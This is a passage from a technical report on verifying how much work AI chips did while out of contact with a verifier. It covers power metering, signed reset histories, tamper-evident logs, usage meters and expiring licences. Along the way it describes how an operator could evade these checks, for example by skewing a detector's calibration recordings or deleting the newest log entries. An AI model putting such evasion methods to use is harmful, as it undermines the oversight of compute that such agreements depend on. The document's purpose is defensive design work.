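Suppose the reset count had risen to 43 as before, but Clock had advanced only ten minutes. The simplest explanation is that the power came back at about 06:50 and flickered once. But the formula allows for more powered time, because each of the two restarts may have erased up to 70 minutes.

| Longest interval between saves | Limit with an accurate clock | Limit with the slowest clock | Most work by eight chips |
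|---|---|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 2 h 30 min | 3 h 42 min | 20 to 30 chip-hours |
| 4 seconds | 10 min | 15 min | 1.4 to 2 chip-hours |

The save interval matters more here than in the original case, so the investigator should look it up first. A signed Time reading of ten minutes would confirm that the current start began at 06:50, but it would not show how long the start with count 42 lasted.

If the host's clock advanced only a little overnight, that would rule out most of the work the server could have done, but not work the chips could have done elsewhere. Their original host might also have been off until 06:50 if they had spent the night in another server.

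### Unreported work on approved firmware

The largest gap in the records is unreported work on approved firmware. The signed records can put a limit on such work only if the server lost power. Evidence about the work itself has to come from outside, most obviously from an electricity meter.

How much a meter can show depends on what the operator claims. If the operator says the server was off, any power draw beyond the management controller's small standby supply would contradict the claim. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 62.9 and 96.2 watts on an NVIDIA A100 with no work running. Eight such chips would draw 500 to 770 watts, so a meter could easily distinguish "idle" from "off". In the nine-hour case, a meter on the server's supply would show when the power failed, when it returned and whether the server did heavy work in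 between.

A claim that the chips were on but idle leaves more room for hidden work, because idle power varies. Allowing for meter error, Kimpson and colleagues put the uncertainty at 41.2 watts. Hidden operations used at least 0.51 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each in their tests, so 41.2 watts could power about 81 trillion operations a second, or about 26% of the A100's peak speed of 312 trillion in a common 16-bit number format. This is a worst case, since the highest idle reading came just after heavy work and the chip's power draw fell within seconds. The average over a whole night would leave less room for hidden work.

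An energy meter is weakest when the chips are doing declared work, because the operator can do that work with less energy than reported and use the difference for hidden work. In the worst case, a total energy reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It falls to 0.059 if the verifier can, among other things, rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

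Faster measurements can also reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took about 200,000 current readings a second. The detector was fitted only to permitted work, which was idling and serving a model to users, and flagged anything different. Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among the serving work. The detector flagged all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

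That detector's accuracy depends on the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the original 340 samples made it miss one kind of disguised training completely, while it still raised no alarms on permitted work. An operator who trained for 90 seconds during set-up could therefore hide that kind of training later, so the verifier has to know what the chip is doing during the recordings. The experiment used a single chip and a small model, so a server with eight chips would need its own trial.

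For a whole data centre, a slower meter could be enough. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, which produces a rhythm in their power draw. In simulations, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Their simulated run uses 90% of the site's AI power, so the method would be useful if thousands of servers went silent together, but it would not detect one server training overnight.

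The network interception devices that Baker and colleagues propose might also miss a job that uses only the eight chips in one server, because that traffic stays inside the machine. The network switch outside might still help. Many switches log when a connected server goes offline and comes back, which would date both restarts without relying on the server. Switches may also count the data that passes through them. A large transfer during the start with count 42 would need an explanation, although an operator could avoid such a transfer by keeping the training data on the server's own disks.

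All of these instruments have to be in place before the silence starts. A meter that shares the server's power supply also needs a battery, or it will stop recording when the verifier most needs it.

### Chips in another server

Neither the limit on the host's powered time nor the chips' own reports can show whether somebody moved the chips. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a way to reject false claims about a machine's location, partly using network evidence. Such a check at 07:00 could show that a chip was not in the building the operator named, but not where it had been at 02:00, when it was not responding.

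The best evidence that a chip was moved is its total driver-loaded time, which stays with the chip. In the nine-hour case, the host could have run for at most 6 hours 25 minutes, allowing for the slowest clock. If the total rose by more than that, the chip must have run in another server, assuming the TPM's records are sound. A smaller rise would not show whether the chip had moved, and the total is unsigned.

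The inspectors and cameras that Scher and Thiergart discuss would close this gap more directly, by counting the chips and checking that they stay where they are. The cameras would need their own batteries, since someone could use a power cut to remove a chip. Baker and colleagues also discuss tamper-proof server enclosures, which would let an inspector see in the morning whether anyone had opened the machine, but these still need to be designed and built.

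*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven a register of chip locations and five tamper-proof cameras. For chips whose activity nobody can verify, the paper describes a stricter rule of switching the hardware off and continuously checking that it stays off.

The effort involved also makes a move a less likely explanation for a single night's silence. Somebody would have to shut the server down, take out the chips, fit them into a second server that the verifier doesn't know about, and reverse all of it before 07:00. Even if the eight chips ran for six hours in the second server, they would gain 48 chip-hours, slightly less than the slowest-clock limit allows in the original server. A move would make more sense during a silence of several weeks, and a verifier should send inspectors before a silence that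 long ends.

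## Records that would account for a silence

The signed records in the nine-hour case were consistent with four explanations. A signed history of the AI chips' own resets would have ruled out at least one of them, as would a log that the operator could not truncate, a meter of how long each chip had run, or a cap on the work a chip could do without new permission. Engineers have specified or tested versions of all four measures, but NVIDIA's published claims for the H100 and Blackwell include none of them.

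### A signed history of resets

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, a design for a small security processor that manufacturers can build into their own chips. CHIPS Alliance (2025), the open-source hardware group behind the specification, intends it for all the main processors in a data centre, including AI chips. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in the chips they design for their own clouds, and AMD in its server products. It adds little to a chip's size or startup time, since it takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on chips that can measure 800 square millimetres, and starts in under 200 milliseconds.

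Caliptra signs a current measurement, which identifies the firmware running now, and a cumulative measurement, which it extends like a PCR each time firmware loads. The cumulative value therefore depends on every version that has run since the last cold boot (a start from no power).

Cloud companies need the cumulative measurement because they update firmware on running machines. Suppose firmware version B has a flaw that versions A and C lack. One device went from A to B to C without restarting, and another went straight from A to C. Both started with A and now run C, so only their cumulative measurements differ. Even a malicious version B could not remove itself from that measurement. The verifier replays a log of the versions and compares the result with the signed value, as it would with a boot log.

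The specification also calls for a reboot counter for each chip component, such as an internal processor. Here is its example, using the earlier toy formula and hashes of 25 for firmware A and 38 for firmware B.

| Event | Reboot counter | Hash added | Cumulative measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold boot with firmware A | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Component resets | 1 | 25 | 3 |
| Update to firmware B | 2 | 38 | 47 |
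| Component resets | 3 | 38 | 82 |
| Component resets | 4 | 38 | 90 |

The event log lists only the firmware loads, A at counter 0 and B at counter 2. The verifier works out the resets from the counter, extends A twice and B three times, and gets 90, which matches the signed value. If an operator reported a counter of 3 to hide a reset, the replay would end at 82 instead.

The verifier should do this replay rather than rely on the counter alone. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v1.0* describes a quote that includes a reset counter for each register, but the signature covers only the register values and the nonce, so someone could alter the counters on the way to the verifier. A counter also increases only when other firmware on the chip sends the command to raise it, so the completeness of the record depends on the manufacturer.

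A larger limitation is that Caliptra's history restarts at each cold boot. If both restarts in the nine-hour case cut the chips' power, the history would cover only the time since the second. It would be much more useful after a silence in which the server kept power, because it could include the chip-only resets and driver reloads that the TPM misses. The TPM could count the cold boots, and Caliptra could record the events between them.

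### Event and measurement logs in SPDM

A log that survived power loss would fill the remaining gap, and SPDM, the standard that the H100 uses for its measurements, now allows for one. DMTF, the industry body behind SPDM, added several relevant features in version 1.3, which its *SPDM 1.3 Features* (2023) summarises.

One feature lets a device report changes in its own state to the verifier without waiting for a request. These notices travel only inside an encrypted session, so an operator who cuts the connection also stops them. Another feature lets the verifier request measurements of pending changes. At 22:00, such a request could have shown that an older firmware release was waiting to load at the next reset.

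The most useful addition is the measurement extension log. The device adds an entry when it loads firmware, changes a setting or does anything else its manufacturer chooses to record, and it signs a running hash of the entries. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) allows a device to clear this log at a reset or keep it, and a device that keeps it may also record the resets. Logs kept through resets on eight chips could have shown how often each chip started during the night and with which firmware.

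All of this is optional, and a manufacturer could implement it in a way that barely helps a verifier. The standard entry has no field for the time. Some entries, including four of the eleven in DMTF's worked example, are informational and left out of the running hash. If a manufacturer recorded resets as informational entries, anyone handling the log could rewrite them and the hash would still match. An agreement would have to require that the hash include resets, and preferably that each entry include a clock reading.

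Storage should not be an obstacle. DMTF's example describes one start in eleven entries, which take up about 500 bytes. At that size, a chip that started once a day for five years would need less than a megabyte.

Adoption has lagged. In December 2025, NVIDIA (2025) still listed SPDM 1.1 for its network devices, and the commands it listed did not include the one that fetches this log.

### Hash-chained logs

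Records of jobs and programs are too bulky to keep inside a chip, so they stay on the operator's disks. A hash chain makes edits to them detectable. Each entry's link is a hash of the previous link and the new entry, computed the same way a PCR is extended. At regular intervals, someone outside the operator's control countersigns and dates the newest link. The countersigner sees only a short number and learns nothing about the entries.

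In this example, the outside party countersigned a link of 12 at 20:00 and a link of 61 at 22:00. The links follow the toy formula.

| Time | Entry | Entry's hash | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | Setting changed | 17 | 53 |
| 20:50 | Chip reset | 73 | 38 |
| 21:30 | Job finished | 44 | 61 |
| 23:10 | Training job started | 29 | 18 |
| 05:20 | Training job ended | 56 | 13 |

If the operator deletes the 20:50 chip reset from the log, the link after the 21:30 entry becomes 9. The outside party holds a signed 61, so the deletion is easy to detect. If the operator instead deletes the last two entries, the log ends at 21:30 with a link of 61. This matches the countersignature, so the log looks like that of a server that did nothing after 22:00.

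Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed an influential log of this kind in the late 1990s. Their machine also replaces its secret key after each entry, so a thief who takes the current key cannot rewrite earlier entries. Replacing the key does not prevent someone from deleting entries from the end of the log.

Logs of this kind have many uses where losing the last few minutes is tolerable. This weakness is serious after a silence, because countersigning stops when contact stops, so the operator can delete any entry from the silent period.

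Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, replaced the chain with a tree of hashes. An auditor can ask the log's keeper to prove that a particular entry is still there, or that today's log extends last week's, without reading the whole log. In a log of a billion entries, a proof needs roughly 30 steps. They reported that their software handled more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second. Four million AI chips each sending one entry an hour would produce about 1,100 entries a second, so one such log could serve them all.

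The tree does not solve the problem of the newest entries either. Crosby and Wallach assume that the machines sending entries are honest, and that somebody compares the log keeper's statements from different times. During a silence nobody outside has seen the new entries, so nobody can make that comparison for them.

A monotonic counter in the TPM would help if the logging software raised it with each entry. The morning reading would then show that two entries were missing, but not what they contained. It would be better for the AI chip to store the newest link itself, in memory that survives a power cut. The operator could still refuse to hand over the last entries, but could not pass off the shortened log as complete.

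The chip would also have to write its own entries, because an operator could start another operating system from a USB stick. The usual logging software would then never run, leaving a consistent log with no record of that session.

### Meters of time on

An ageing sensor estimates how long a chip has been running from wear in its transistors. A common design uses two ring oscillators, which are loops of simple circuits that switch back and forth at a steady rate. One runs whenever the chip runs, and slows with use. The other runs only during measurements and hardly ages, so the difference between their speeds grows with operating time.

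Researchers have built such sensors into small test chips, mainly to catch second-hand parts that dealers sell as new. The sensors were effective at this in tests on 90-nanometre chips. But the results mostly concern distinguishing used chips from new ones, which is easier than measuring one night's work on a chip that has been running for a year.

The difference arises because transistors age quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Suppose the slowdown grows with the fifth root of operating time and reaches 3% after a year of continuous use. The first nine hours would account for a quarter of that 3%. Nine more hours at the end of the year would add only about six parts per million, far less than the effect of an ordinary change in temperature. Part of the wear also reverses when a chip rests, and deliberate treatment can reverse more of it.

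These sensors seem to be rare on the market. *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023) reports that chips with dedicated ageing sensors are uncommon among embedded devices, the small computers inside other products, and that most measurements of ageing need external equipment. *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows* (2026) uses test programs instead of a sensor to find the highest frequency at which a small processor still works. The method detected degradation in devices that the researchers had exposed to harsh conditions. None of these experiments used a large processor.

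A digital counter would suit a verifier better. The chip could burn one bit of permanent memory for every hour it runs, which would take about 88,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes, over ten years. Researchers have designed sensors that store usage time in permanent memory, and found that these could identify even parts that had been used very briefly. An H100's board already stores a similar figure, the total time its driver has been loaded. The easiest improvement may be for NVIDIA to have the chip sign that total, which would make it much harder to hide that the chip had spent a night in another server.

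### Meters of time off

A decay timer measures how long a device had no power. *TARDIS* (Rahmati, Salajegheh and colleagues, 2012) describes one for contactless cards and similar devices that have no battery and therefore no clock. The software fills part of the memory with ones. When the power goes, a capacitor (a small store of charge) preserves the memory's contents for a while, then the cells begin to lose their values. At the next start, the software counts how many ones have turned to zeros and looks up the corresponding time in a table. Once about half have turned, the decay is complete, and the timer shows only that the outage lasted longer than it can measure.

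The capacitor determines the range. The researchers estimated the ranges for a small microcontroller at 26.5 °C from the voltage on each capacitor as it drained.

| Capacitor (microfarads) | First cells decay after | All cells have decayed after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 | 2 min 55 s | 3 min 45 s |
| 100 | 19 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 | 3.3 hours | 5.9 hours |
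| 10,000 | 40 hours | More than 54 hours |

None of these timers would have timed a seven-hour power cut. The 1,000-microfarad timer would show only that the cut lasted more than 5.9 hours, and the 10,000-microfarad timer would show only that it lasted less than 40 hours. A capacitor of about 2,000 microfarads could probably time it, and a set of timers with different capacitors could time most outages.

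Within its range, the timer can be consistent. On five radio-powered tags, it ran out after 12.03 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.11 seconds. Heat is the main source of error. Warming a microcontroller from 28 to 50 °C cut the decay time by about 80%. Rahmati and colleagues correct for this by recording the temperature at each start, but an AI chip that loses power during a job is hot and then cools for an unknown time. An operator with physical control of the chip could also distort the timer on purpose.

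The researchers tested only microcontrollers with at most 8 kilobytes of memory. Larger memories drained the charge faster, so an AI chip would need a small separate memory for the decay timer. A server can also have a sealed clock with its own battery, which would measure the time without power more accurately. Decay timers make most sense as a backup for when that battery fails.

### Licences that run out

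All of these records require the verifier to reconstruct what a chip did while it was silent, whereas an operating licence limits how much it could have done. The chip receives a signed permission for a certain amount of work, counts down as it computes, and stops when the allowance reaches zero unless a new permission arrives. If renewal depends on an accepted report, a silent chip can do only the work left in its allowance, wherever it is and whichever operating system its host runs.

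The benefit depends almost entirely on the size of the allowance. The table shows the most work that silent chips could do if they started with a full allowance.

| Allowance per chip | Eight chips, nine hours | 2,000 chips, 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 16 chip-hours | 4,000 chip-hours |
| 24 hours | 72 chip-hours | 48,000 chip-hours |
| 90 days | 72 chip-hours | 2.88 million chip-hours |

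A 24-hour allowance would have made no difference on the night in question, but during the longer silence it would limit the chips to under 2% of the work they could otherwise do. A two-hour allowance would limit the chips in both cases, but it would also stop honest work two hours into a network failure. The operator could make such interruptions less likely with a second connection to the verifier.

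The remaining allowance would also measure how long a chip had worked. If a chip had 120 minutes left at 22:00 and signed a statement at 07:00 that it had 114, it did six minutes of work overnight.

#### The flexHEG design

The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, inside a tamper-proof enclosure that also contains the chip's memory. The processor can read all data and instructions going in and out, sign claims about them and, if its owners choose, enforce rules. If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the signing key and can be set to disable the chip permanently.

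The paper suggests that the guarantee processor could block the chip unless it installs a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months. This would keep the rules current but, as the table shows, would not usefully limit what the chip could do during a two-month silence. The interval is programmable, so an agreement could shorten it. The paper also describes licences for particular kinds of computation, such as training above a certain size.

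Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Ansari's survey rates the flexHEG design, on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor.

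Ansari describes a different design, by James Petrie alone, which spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks licences itself and controls a piece of circuitry the chip needs. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The H100 already has counters for the operations it performs. Ansari considers these the cheapest way to build a meter but the weakest against a determined operator, because they were built for debugging and firmware can access them.

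Ansari cites a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, and compares it with Intel On Demand, an existing product that is commercially similar because it sells processor features by licence.

Leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop metering, according to an estimate that Ansari quotes, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work started now, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep running for years with limited guarantees or none, although parts of the design might be added to existing hardware.

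### Objections

Companies will worry about secrecy, because a log of every job would reveal to a rival what a laboratory is working on, and even its total operating hours would reveal how busy it is. But most of the records above need no details of the work. A reset history contains firmware hashes, and a countersigned link contains nothing readable. A guarantee processor could sign a statement that a total was below an agreed limit without revealing the total. The operator would have to disclose the full log only in a dispute, perhaps to an inspector whom both sides accept.

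Trust in the manufacturer is harder to resolve. Anyone can read Caliptra's circuit design and firmware, and NCC Group (2023), a security company, reviewed its permanent code and firmware against objectives that Microsoft set. But reading a design does not show that a factory followed it, and the specification leaves manufacturing and physical layout to each chip maker. The specification also requires both the vendor and the chip's owner to sign the firmware. Under an agreement, the owner is the operator, so the verifier provides neither signature. A state that distrusts the vendor would want to sign the firmware too, and to take apart a random sample of chips.

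Permanent records use up memory. Caliptra's rollback protection counts in fuses, and the specification calls for at least 64 steps, to be used sparingly. A chip that used one step per restart and restarted twice a week would exhaust 64 steps in 32 weeks. Flash memory can be rewritten thousands of times, so a log saved once per restart would stay well within its limits. A usage meter that saved every minute would write 2.6 million times in five years and would have to spread those writes over many cells. Saving every hour would take far fewer writes, but the meter could lose up to an hour of usage at each power cut, much as the TPM's clock can lose time.

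The strongest objection is that an attacker who obtained the licence renewal keys, or a government that controlled them, could shut down a rival's data centres. For this reason, Ansari thinks the main obstacle to remote disabling is political. Ansari reports proposals to require approval from several governments, though nobody has designed such a system in detail. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

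A gentler penalty would lower the stakes of a silence. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals for offering only on-off control, and argues for continuous control over how fast a chip runs AI. If a chip slowed down gradually as its reports became overdue, an honest operator could keep working through a short fault, while a long silence would still bring a severe slowdown.

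Logs and meters carry less of this risk because they cannot stop the chip. They do add code and memory that an attacker might exploit, and hardware attacks on attestation would undermine them along with every other signed record. This is a reason to start with the smallest additions, such as a signed reset count and a signed total of operating hours, which need little new circuitry and no control over the chip.
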